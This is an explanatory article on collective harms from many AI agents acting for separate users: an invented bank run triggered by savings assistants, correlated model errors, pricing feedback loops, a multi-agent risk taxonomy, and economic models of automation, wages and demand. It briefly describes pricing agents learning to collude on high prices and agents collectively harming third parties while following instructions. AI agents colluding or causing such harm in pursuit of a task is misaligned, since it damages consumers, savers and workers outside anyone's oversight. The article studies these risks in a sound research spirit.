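# Collective harms from widespread AI agents that no single system intends

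## What does it mean for many AI agents to cause a harm that none intends?

Collective harm from AI agents occurs when many AI systems in the same market or society each follow their own user's instructions but together cause damage that no user, developer or firm chose. Researchers in economics, finance and AI safety call it multi-agent risk, structural risk or systemic risk, among other names. These harms include lower pay, higher prices, market crashes and bank failures.

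In an invented case, a small bank holds $50 million in deposits, keeps $5 million in cash and has lent out the rest. A thousand of its customers, each with $20,000 in uninsured savings, use AI assistants with a standing instruction to keep the money safe. One morning a news site mistakenly reports heavy losses at the bank, which is in fact sound. Transfers are free, and customers who leave their money in the bank could lose all of it, so 600 assistants order transfers within minutes. The other 400 had rated the report as doubtful, but they detect that the bank's payments have slowed and order transfers too. The cash covers the first 250. To pay the remaining $15 million, the bank would have to sell its loans at once, far below their value, and it fails by lunchtime. The transfers caused the failure, although each assistant acted reasonably on a sensible instruction.

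An AI agent here means an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they can make plans, cope with uncertain outcomes and delegate work to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the mechanism as a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The observing step matters most for collective harm, because one agent may be observing what another has just done.

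Systemic risk is the risk of damage to a whole system, such as a market or an economy, rather than to one participant. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes it from model risk, the danger that one institution loses money because its model is wrong. A single faulty agent poses model risk. When many agents run on the same underlying model, the concern is whether their failures are independent or move together, and whether the combined failures can exceed what an institution can bear even though each agent looks acceptable alone.

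### Three routes to collective harm

The bank failed through an externality, a correlation and a feedback loop, and any of these can do damage without the others.

An externality is an effect of a decision on people other than the one who makes it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little convenience, while restaurants hold empty tables and other diners find none. People could already do this, but they rarely do because ringing forty restaurants is tedious. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social arrangements work only because there are physical limits on how many people there are and how much each can do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise observes that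 many institutions rely on large-scale action taking time, money and labour. Externalities also add up. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents draw on a shared energy reserve, and each withdrawal meets one agent's need, but together the withdrawals empty the reserve. A firm that replaces staff with AI may similarly harm other firms, which lose the laid-off workers as customers.

Correlation here means that many agents make the same choice at the same time because they share the same information, instructions or model. For example, when a main road is blocked, a navigation app is right to direct any one driver to a side street, but directing a thousand drivers there will jam it.

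Correlated errors can be dangerous even when each agent seldom errs. Suppose each of the thousand savings assistants has a 1 per cent chance, on any day, of misreading the bank's accounts and moving the money. If the errors are independent, about ten assistants err each day, and even fifty errors in a day almost never happen. A bank with cash for 250 transfers is safe. Now suppose all the assistants run on one model and misread the same accounts in the same way. All thousand err together on one day in a hundred, and none err on the other days. The average is still ten errors a day, but the bank now fails once every hundred days on average. Each assistant's error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring that rate alone would not reveal the difference.

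In a feedback loop, the result of an action prompts more of the same action. The 400 cautious assistants at the bank reacted to a delay that the first 600 had caused. Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. If one seller's program always charges 30 per cent more than its rival, and the rival program always charges 1 per cent less than the first, each full round multiplies the price by 1.30 × 0.99, or 1.287, and a $100 book passes $24 million on the fiftieth round. If the first program added only half a per cent, the multiplier would be just under 1 and the price would slowly fall. Each rule looks harmless to the seller who wrote it, but whether the price rises or falls depends on the product of the two rules' multipliers.

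The routes often combine. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as household energy, with a few large sellers and many AI agents shopping for customers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a very large number of customers switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too, and the customers keep moving from seller to seller.

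Different kinds of agents can also form a loop. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, published on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical fault at one internet provider. Its customers' agents rent servers elsewhere, and the agents guarding those servers treat the surge of requests as a possible attack and lock new customers out. These agents have different makers and purposes, so a wider variety of models would not have prevented the lockout.

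### How this differs from misuse, misalignment and collusion

Discussions of AI risk have usually divided it into accident risk and misuse risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* defines accident risk as coming from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk as coming from people who use systems for malicious ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that some dangers fit neither category, such as the effect AI might have on the stability of nuclear deterrence. The bank failure also fits neither, because nobody used the assistants to attack the bank and no assistant malfunctioned.

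None of the assistants was misaligned either. In the narrow sense that most AI researchers now use, an aligned system acts according to the values and preferences of the person it works for. A better-aligned savings assistant would have moved the money sooner. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents, each aligned with its own user, can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when their objectives are very similar. This is a claim about what is possible, and it is hard to isolate in experiments with real models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts the claim but concedes that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Bad collective results in the laboratory may therefore be partly due to flaws in the individual agents.

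Collusion ordinarily means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. The savings assistants exchanged no messages and had no common plan, so they did not collude. The boundary is less clear for pricing, because software that learns from experience may learn that not undercutting a rival earns more, and may settle on high prices that no developer or seller asked for. Such a case belongs to this subject because no person intended the harm, unlike a cartel that uses agents to carry out its members' agreement.

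Some experts doubt that these effects deserve a separate category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one respondent called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks". This is partly right, because interaction between agents can spread a single agent's error or a deliberate attack, and real incidents will often have mixed causes. But it does not describe the bank case, in which no agent had a prior fault for the interaction to amplify.

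### Why tests of single agents can miss it

A developer testing the savings assistant would probably show it an alarming report and check that it protected the money. The assistant would pass by doing the same thing that made the bank fail, and more tests of this kind would only produce more passes. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. They add that such failures often take many rounds of interaction to build up, which a question-and-answer test does not allow. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the standard tests, also says that nobody can predict collusion or cascading failures from single-agent results.

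Testing the agents together is the obvious way to look for such harms, but it is difficult. The number of possible situations multiplies with every agent (ten agents that can each be in ten states give ten billion combinations), and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat each trial many times. When the agents belong to different firms, no one firm can assemble them all, and each sees only its own part of the pattern.

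Investigators face a related difficulty afterwards, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions and no single step was decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. A perfect log of the bank's last morning would show a thousand defensible transfers. The law may struggle too, since liability often depends on someone's failure to take reasonable care.

### The 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent risks

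The most detailed survey of this topic is the report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions. Two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance through but block it because one learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left. Conflict happens when agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate. It requires no hostility and covers any outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making another worse off, from a war to an overfished lake. Collusion happens when agents, such as sellers, cooperate where we want them to compete.

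The bank failure counts as conflict under these definitions because each assistant served a different saver, and the savers could have done better together. If all thousand had left their money in the bank, the 750 it could not pay would have been better off, and the 250 who got their money out would have been no worse off. The taxonomy classes a very similar case as conflict, in which assistants switch so readily between financial products that they drain a bank of deposits.

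The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of the failures. Some are more relevant to unintended harm than others.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Bearing on harm that nobody intends |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole network | Central; includes the correlated failure of agents that run on similar models |
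| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and produce loops, cycles or chaos | Central; includes feedback loops |
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have knowledge that others lack | Partial; the bank's assistants could not see one another's orders, but deliberate deception also belongs here |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use them to threaten | Partial; the savers had no way to promise one another to stay |
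| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour certain dispositions and abilities | Partial; buyers who favour the toughest negotiating agent may fill a market with aggressive ones |
| Emergent agency | A group shows goals or abilities that no member has | Partial, and speculative by the authors' own account |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new ways to attack and new targets | Mostly outside; an attacker means harm |

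The scheme classifies harms by the agents' goals, not by anyone's intentions, so unintended harms fall under different headings. It has no heading for jobs or pay, although much of the economic argument about collective harm concerns them. According to the paper that presents the scheme, most of the risks it describes had not yet appeared in early 2025.

### The objection that none of this is new

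An economist could object that these harms are an old subject. Factories polluted rivers and depositors ran on banks long before anyone wrote software, and economists class such cases as market failures. Those who warn about agents largely agree. Hammond and colleagues state that their risk factors are not specific to AI, and Reid and colleagues match the strategic failures they describe with familiar ones in human markets, including the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each take what suits them until it is gone. If the problems are old, so are many of the remedies. Communities have sustained shared resources for long periods with monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated penalties.

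But agents may differ from people in ways that weaken those remedies. Human depositors take hours or days to act, which gives a regulator time to step in, while a cascade between faster agents could finish before the regulator acts. Reid and colleagues think the new element is very fast loops outside the part of finance that already has them. Agents can also be very numerous, since a developer who has paid once to train a model can run millions of copies.

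Those copies also share their flaws. A thousand workers will differ in their judgements, whereas a thousand instances of one agent may all judge the same way. People also imitate one another and read the same newspapers, so this is a difference of degree, and we need to measure how large it is.

People also check little of what agents do. If a thousand agents each make ten decisions an hour and a review takes one minute, checking them all would occupy about 167 people full time. Reviewers under such a load tend to approve decisions without much thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents' failures can cause harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene.

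Similarity between agents could also help. Hammond and colleagues cite work in decision theory on how an agent should act when facing a near-copy of itself. The agent can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so cooperating is better for both. In the bank example, an assistant that reasoned this way would conclude that if it withdrew its user's savings, the other 999 would probably withdraw too, and that the savings were safer left where they were.

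## How can firms that each gain from automation all end up worse off?

A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps all the saved wages, but other firms bear most of the sales lost when its laid-off workers spend less. This loss of sales is called a demand externality. If every firm automates, each one also loses sales because of everyone else's layoffs, and the lost sales can offset much of the saving or even exceed it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a small model to show when this happens and how large the loss can be.

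### The model step by step

The model has N identical firms in one industry, each with L tasks to do. Paying a person to do a task costs w. AI does the task equally well at a lower cost, c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. A firm's automation rate, α, is the share of its tasks done by AI.

Automation gets harder as it proceeds because firms automate the easy tasks first. The model represents this with an integration friction, k. A firm that has reached automation rate α pays an extra kα to automate the next task, so costs rise faster when k is larger.

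A displaced worker recovers a fraction η (eta) of the old wage, w, from a new job, benefits or other sources, and so loses (1 − η)w. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Everyone else spends a fixed amount, A, on those products.

The N firms sell the same product at the same price and share the sales equally. When one of them automates a task, total sales fall by ℓ, but that firm loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

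A firm deciding about its next task compares the saving, s, with the friction, kα, and its own lost sales, ℓ/N. It stops automating when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss, ℓ, and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k when both rates lie between 0 and 1. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss itself. The gap widens as more firms compete, reaching half its maximum with two firms and six-sevenths with seven.

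### A worked example

In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, there are seven firms, the wage is 1, and AI costs 0.3 per task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products (λ = 0.5), displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay (η = 0.3), and k = 1. Each automated task saves the firm 0.7 but reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05.

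Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks (0.7 − 0.05), but the seven would do best together if each automated 35 per cent (0.7 − 0.35).

When every firm automates at rate α, profit per task-position (a slot that either a person or AI can fill) rises by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 compared with no automation. The gain is about 0.061 at 35 per cent automation but about 0.016 at 65 per cent, so at the higher rate firms forgo nearly three-quarters of what they could have gained. Workers' total income, including what displaced workers recover, also falls further, to 54.5 per cent of its starting level instead of 75.5 per cent.

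The 35 per cent rate is best only for owners. In this example, any automation lowers workers' income, and by the paper's formula even a planner who valued a dollar of that income half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation.

The firms here are worse off than they would be under an agreement, but still slightly better off than with no AI. But if displaced workers recover 20 per cent of their pay instead of 30, each firm automates about 64 per cent of its tasks and earns 0.014 less profit per task-position than it would with no automation.

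### Why foresight and talk do not help

Suppose all seven owners understand the model perfectly and promise one another to stop at 35 per cent. The table gives one firm's change in profit per task-position, depending on what it and its six rivals do.

| This firm automates | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The firm gains 0.045 by breaking the promise, whether or not its rivals keep it. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. It remains the best choice even if the firm knows that its rivals will automate, or that everyone will regret it.

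These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though all would do better by cooperating. Falk and Tsoukalas use the name for a version of the model without friction (k = 0), where firms automate everything or nothing. A firm then automates everything whenever the saving s is greater than ℓ/N, its own share of the lost sales. If s is also greater than ℓ, the whole loss, full automation is best for the firms jointly, so the dilemma arises only when s is between ℓ/N and ℓ.

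For example, suppose AI costs 0.6 per task, so s = 0.4. Suppose also that workers spend 80 per cent of their income in the industry and recover 20 per cent of lost pay, so ℓ = 0.64. With seven firms, a firm gains about 0.31 on each task it automates, after subtracting 0.09 for its own lost sales. But when all seven automate, each loses 0.24 per task.

An agreement among only some of the firms would solve part of the problem. If six of the seven firms could bind themselves to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 40 per cent, while the seventh would stay at 65 per cent and benefit from the customers the others had preserved. Even that deal would be hard to keep, because firms cannot easily observe how much of a rival's work AI does. Automation is also costly to undo, so the threat of later retaliation does little to restrain a firm now. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax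 on each automated task would close the gap completely.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The basic model has one industry, identical firms, a fixed wage and owners who spend none of their profits in the industry. Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of these assumptions and find that the gap usually narrows without closing. The next table applies their formulas to the worked example, with one change at a time.

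| Change to the example | Firms automate | Best joint rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Two firms instead of seven | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 |
| Wage of 0.8 instead of 1 | 46% | 22% | 24 |
| Owners spend half their profits in the industry | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Workers spend 5% of income in the industry, not 50% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 3 |
| Displaced workers recover all their pay | 70% | 70% | 0 |
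| Displaced workers earn 20% more than before | 71% | 80% | −9 |

Falling wages reduce both the saving from automation and the spending lost when a worker is laid off. They do not change the fraction of that lost spending that each firm bears, so the gap between the firms' individual and collective incentives remains. The gap would disappear if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, but the paper calls that a Pyrrhic solution because the workers who kept their jobs would earn little more than the machines cost.

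Owners' spending, by contrast, returns some of the savings to the industry as sales, which affects each firm's choice in the same way as having fewer competitors. If owners spend half their profits in the industry, the seven firms behave as if there were four.

Free entry does not solve the problem either. Lower profits discourage new firms, but when firms do enter, each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

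Better AI widens the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates faster than its rivals also takes some of their customers. All the firms try this, so nobody's market share changes. Suppose each firm has one unit of tasks, and customers other than the industry's workers spend 10 in total. AI that produces 10 per cent more than a person would raise the rate firms choose from 65 to about 78 per cent, while the best joint rate would stay at 35 per cent. Each firm would earn less than if none of them automated.

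These results measure profits and incomes in money, so they leave out the benefit to buyers of lower prices. In the basic model, the industry makes the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, the price falls too. With the same figure for outside spending, the price at 65 per cent automation is about 12 per cent below its starting level. Workers whose income has fallen by 45 per cent are still worse off, but other customers are better off. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains to consumers when AI raises output.

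A more serious limitation is that the model covers only one industry. People rarely spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, and call-centre workers may buy almost nothing from the companies that hire call centres. With a realistic λ for one industry, the gap nearly disappears, as the fifth row of the table shows. According to the paper, modelling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce sales in every other industry. Both points can be right, since the loss still exists but falls mostly outside the industry. Its firms would therefore ignore it even if they reached a perfect agreement. Measuring the whole loss requires a model of the whole economy, where interest rates, investment and government budgets also respond.

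A model that treats all firms as identical may understate the damage. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of human capability to the model and compares the result with an extension by Takuma Kimura that lets the chance of re-employment vary. The automation rates are the same as in the original model when all firms automate equally, but the erosion increases the total loss when some firms automate more than others.

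In the last row of the table, the effect reverses. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs (η > 1), each layoff eventually adds to demand. Firms then automate too little, because most of the extra sales go to other firms. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better jobs eventually, and they mention the skilled work created by building data centres. But they think η is below 1 in most economies today, because studies of earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. Those studies tracked people who lost their jobs, whereas total demand depends on the pay of all workers, including any who gain from the new technology, so the right value of η could be higher than the studies suggest.

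According to the paper, displacement has not yet reached the scale needed for the trap to close. The sign to look for would be profits falling at the same time as mass layoffs, whereas ordinary models of competition predict that a cost-cutting technology raises profits.

### A version in which expectations matter

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) challenges the conclusion that talk is useless. It keeps the idea that layoffs shrink other firms' markets but changes the choice that firms face. In its model, law offices, design studios and similar businesses in one region all use AI already. Each decides whether to keep a full team of specialists alongside it or let AI take over part of the team's work. Keeping the full team means a higher fixed payroll cost, but the firm keeps more of every dollar it earns because it pays less in usage fees to an AI supplier outside the region.

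This invented example shows the difference. A full team costs $1 million a year. After AI fees, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 60 cents if it has automated half the team. Clients outside the region spend $1.2 million per firm, local workers spend 80 per cent of their wages on local services, and the owners also live outside the region. Sales per firm are therefore $2 million if all the firms keep their teams and $1.6 million if they all automate. One firm is too small to affect total sales, and its profit is as follows.

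| This firm | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full team | $0.80 million | $0.44 million |
| Automates half its team | $0.70 million | $0.46 million |

Automation is no longer best in every case. A firm does better to keep its team if the others keep theirs, and to automate if they automate. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns far more when they all keep their teams. If firms expect local demand to recover, they rebuild their teams and bring about the recovery, but if they expect a slump, they cut staff and cause one. Talk can therefore help firms reach the better outcome. Temporary support can too, because once all the firms have rebuilt their teams, they will keep them without it.

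A modest improvement in AI can remove that possibility. If an automated firm keeps 66 cents of each dollar instead of 60, it earns $0.82 million when the others keep their teams, compared with $0.80 million if it keeps its own. Automating is now each firm's best choice whatever the others do. All the firms therefore automate and earn about $0.56 million each, which is the trap that Falk and Tsoukalas describe. Banerjee and Wang treat this as the case where the effect of local demand is too weak to outweigh what each firm gains by automating.

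Falk and Tsoukalas find that owners' spending narrows the gap, but in the regional model, local ownership can widen the range of conditions in which both outcomes are possible, because AI fees leave the region no matter who owns the firms. Flexible wages narrow that range. The ownership result depends on the fees going to a distant supplier, so it should be weaker for a country that is home to the AI companies.

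### Where the saved wages go

A more basic objection is that money saved on wages still goes to someone, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. Albrecht (2026) made this case in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, published in February, a few weeks before Falk and Tsoukalas's paper. It responded to a widely read essay by Citrini Research that imagined AI layoffs causing an economic crisis in 2028. If the share of income paid to workers falls from 56 to 46 per cent, the difference goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest, and those savings pay for investment such as data centres. Falling prices also help limit a downturn, because people buy more when things are cheaper. Albrecht accepts that downward spirals sometimes happen but thinks that anyone predicting one must explain why these usual checks would fail.

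This is a fair challenge to the basic trap model, which leaves out investment and includes owners' spending only in an extension. If spending and investment returned nearly all profits to the same firms as sales, the gap would nearly close. But the accounting argument does not establish how much an economy produces, because output equals income in a slump as well as in a boom. If owners try to save more than firms want to invest, total income can fall until saving matches investment.

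The economist Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives an example in which AI cuts output by almost half. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. Workers at first receive 60 per cent of income, so the average is 62 cents. Baseline spending, which does not depend on income, is 38, so output settles at 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

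That version assumes no investment. When Imas adds investment, output stays at 100 only if investment rises from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to cause that rise, output drops to about 37.

Imas nevertheless doubts that AI will shrink the economy, because a fall in the workers' share to 5 per cent is extreme, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act first. The assumption about wants matters most. If baseline spending stays at 40, output falls once the workers' share drops below about 57 per cent, only three points under its starting level. If cheaper goods raised baseline spending to 50, the share would have to drop below 43 per cent. A contraction therefore requires extreme conditions only if people buy a good deal more when prices fall.

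*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), which models saving in more detail, also finds that automation can have good or bad outcomes. Output, consumption and capital all rise in a scenario where productivity gains dominate. In a less favourable one, automation leaves low-skilled workers with less income and lowers consumption and capital. A rough check against data suggests that other sources of demand offset most of the demand lost from workers exposed to AI. But only part of the profit from AI turns into consumption, because a small group owns most shares.

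### A slump or a boom

None of these models includes a central bank responsible for keeping people employed. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes one, and finds that the same advance in AI can produce a slump or a boom depending on what the bank does.

The model economy has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who own the machines and save much of their income. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do. This raises potential output (the amount the economy could produce) but lowers the labour share (the part of total income paid to workers). In the numerical example, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, and potential output eventually rises by 10 per cent.

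Suppose first that the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed. Let output start at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to capitalists. Workers spend all of their 60 on firms' output. Capitalists' consumption and firms' investment must buy the other 40, and in the model a fixed interest rate keeps their sum at 40. When capitalists' share of output rises from 40 to 43 per cent, output must shrink until 43 per cent of it equals 40, at about 93. Workers then receive 57 per cent of 93, or 53, which is nearly 12 per cent less than before.

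Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. A firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but when many firms do so, total demand falls, and even some of the firms that automate may sell less than before. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, however, replacing labour cuts the cost of a task by about 23 per cent, and the automating firms sell about a fifth more. The firms that do not change their methods sell 7 or 8 per cent less.

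Suppose instead that the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed. Firms invest heavily in the new machines, and output climbs towards 110. Workers receive 57 per cent of that, or 62.7, which is 4.5 per cent more than they started with. The labour share falls by the same amount as in the slump, but workers end up better off. Their consumption drops at first and recovers only as firms build up their capital.

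If a central bank could always do this, the trap would look much less dangerous. New spending elsewhere would replace what laid-off workers stopped spending, and the economy-wide loss that Falk and Tsoukalas call ℓ would be close to zero, though particular industries and regions could still lose customers.

Fornaro and Wolf describe two limits on the bank's power. The first is inflation in the early years. AI reduces firms' demand for labour before its productivity gains fully arrive, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut nominal wages, so real wages fall through rising prices. A bank that refused to let inflation rise would have to accept some unemployment.

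The second limit comes after the investment boom fades, when low spending by workers reduces the interest rate needed for full employment. In a version of the example where safe bonds pay only 0.5 per cent at the start, that rate eventually falls below zero, and the central bank cannot cut its own rate that far. Unemployment rises and firms invest less, which also reduces what the economy can produce in future. The paper suggests employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to support the central bank in both periods.

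They stress that they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely result. Their model covers only AI's replacement of labour, and they note that if AI also speeds up scientific discovery, the prospect of faster growth could raise investment and consumption. The danger is greatest where interest rates are already low and governments are slow to act, because the central bank then has little room to make up for the spending lost to layoffs.

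## When would widespread AI agents push wages down?

Widespread automation can lower wages even if spending holds up and everyone who wants work finds it. Wages fall when the labour share drops faster than output per worker rises. In Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment example, workers gained because output rose by more than the labour share fell. A single firm that hands work to AI agents barely affects the going wage and has no reason to consider that effect, but thousands of firms doing the same can change wages substantially.

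### Four forces on pay

Economists usually study this with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines (including AI agents and the computers that run them). When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it compete for the remaining work, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect). The productivity effect pushes wages up, because automation makes production cheaper, output grows, and more output requires more of the tasks that only people can do. Wages also rise if the economy creates new tasks for people, or if firms invest in more machines and labour becomes scarce by comparison.

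A small example shows how output can rise while the wage falls. It uses a formula from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The economy has one unit of labour, L, and one unit of machines, K, and a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a worker. The tasks are complements, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). If machines can do a share Φ (phi) of the tasks, then

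output = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

and the wage is (output × (1 − Φ)/L)².

| Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 1 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 40% | 1 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.41 | 1.46 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 67% |

Early automation raises the wage because it puts idle machines to use. But when automation goes from 30 to 50 per cent with no new machines, output rises by 16 per cent and the wage falls by 31 per cent. At 30 per cent, each human task gets 1.4 units of labour and each automated task gets 3.3 units of machines, so human work limits output and earns a premium. At 50 per cent, each task gets two units of either labour or machines, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of machines. Further automation would change nothing, because there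 are too few machines to take over more tasks.

The last two rows show the effect of investment. With 52 per cent more machines the wage recovers completely, and with twice as many it passes its earlier peak.

New human tasks also help keep wages up. If they replaced old machine tasks at half the pace of automation, the automated share would settle at 40 per cent instead of 50, and the wage at 1.33. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, cites estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but ran at about half its pace from 1987 to 2017. Korinek and Suh leave new tasks out, arguing that a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines small mental operations that people already performed. If that is right, AI that can do those operations may soon do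 the new job as well.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do everything people can. Until then, wages fall if automation reduces the work left for people faster than the accumulation of machines makes people scarce again, and rise if automation is slower.

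Suppose first that there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so some always remain. In the paper's illustration, the number of machines can eventually grow by 18 per cent a year. That leads to three long-run outcomes.

| Yearly shrinkage of the human share of tasks | What happens to wages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | They grow, and faster automation raises their growth | 1% shrinkage gives 2% wage growth |
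| 9% to 18% | They grow, but faster automation slows their growth | 15% shrinkage gives 6% wage growth |
| Above 18% | They fall to what a machine earns and stay there | 20% shrinkage gives no growth |

These thresholds are generous because they rely on growth of 18 per cent, which no large economy has sustained. The model reaches that rate only because its machines, which can do nearly everything, can also produce more machines. If the number of machines grew by 5 per cent a year, wages would collapse once the human share shrank by more than 5 per cent a year.

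If human tasks instead have a maximum complexity, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. The collapse comes before the last task is automated. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse. If full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. By the paper's formulas, the wage ends up about 64 per cent below its starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.

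Wages can recover after a collapse. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new machines have accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Rising wages are also poor evidence that wages will keep rising. Korinek and Suh describe an economy with ten units of machines for each unit of labour and tasks that depend very heavily on one another. The wage climbs to 6.7 times its initial level by the time machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, then falls by about 85 per cent before they can do 91 per cent.

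Two additions to the model change its wage predictions. If production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, that limit eventually holds back investment, and automation pushes wages down. When such a resource earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even at the slow pace of automation that would otherwise let them rise forever. But if AI also speeds up research, the resulting technology improves everyone's output, and wages can start rising again even after machines have matched people at everything.

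### What investment does to the forecasts for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues put all four forces into one model of the US economy. By 2030, AI does 12 per cent of the economy's work tasks in their "substantial" scenario and 30 per cent in their "extreme" one. They don't say how likely either scenario is. The next table compares each with an economy without AI, under three assumptions about how many more machines investors supply when the rental price rises by 1 per cent.

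| Extra machines supplied | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the paper's main assumption) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| As many as firms want at the old price | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

The same AI can raise or lower the average wage, depending on how easily the economy adds data centres and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues' main assumption of 3 per cent is higher than historical saving rates would imply over five years. They chose it because computing equipment is financed on a world market and can be built in a year or two.

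AI that does a task slightly more cheaply than a worker is worse for wages than AI that does it much more cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the machine's owner, however small the saving, but the productivity gain is only as large as the saving. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the cost of a task by about 36 per cent. If it cut the cost by only 10 per cent and nothing else changed, the average wage would be about 2 per cent below its level without AI, instead of 2 per cent above, according to the paper's formulas.

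An average can also hide large losses. Under the main assumption in the extreme scenario, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 33.6 per cent higher. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds that workers whom AI can replace lose during the transition, while workers who complement it gain throughout. Manual workers' gains in the extreme scenario depend on robots not improving much by 2030, because AI can do only cognitive work in the model.

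### A ceiling set by the price of computing

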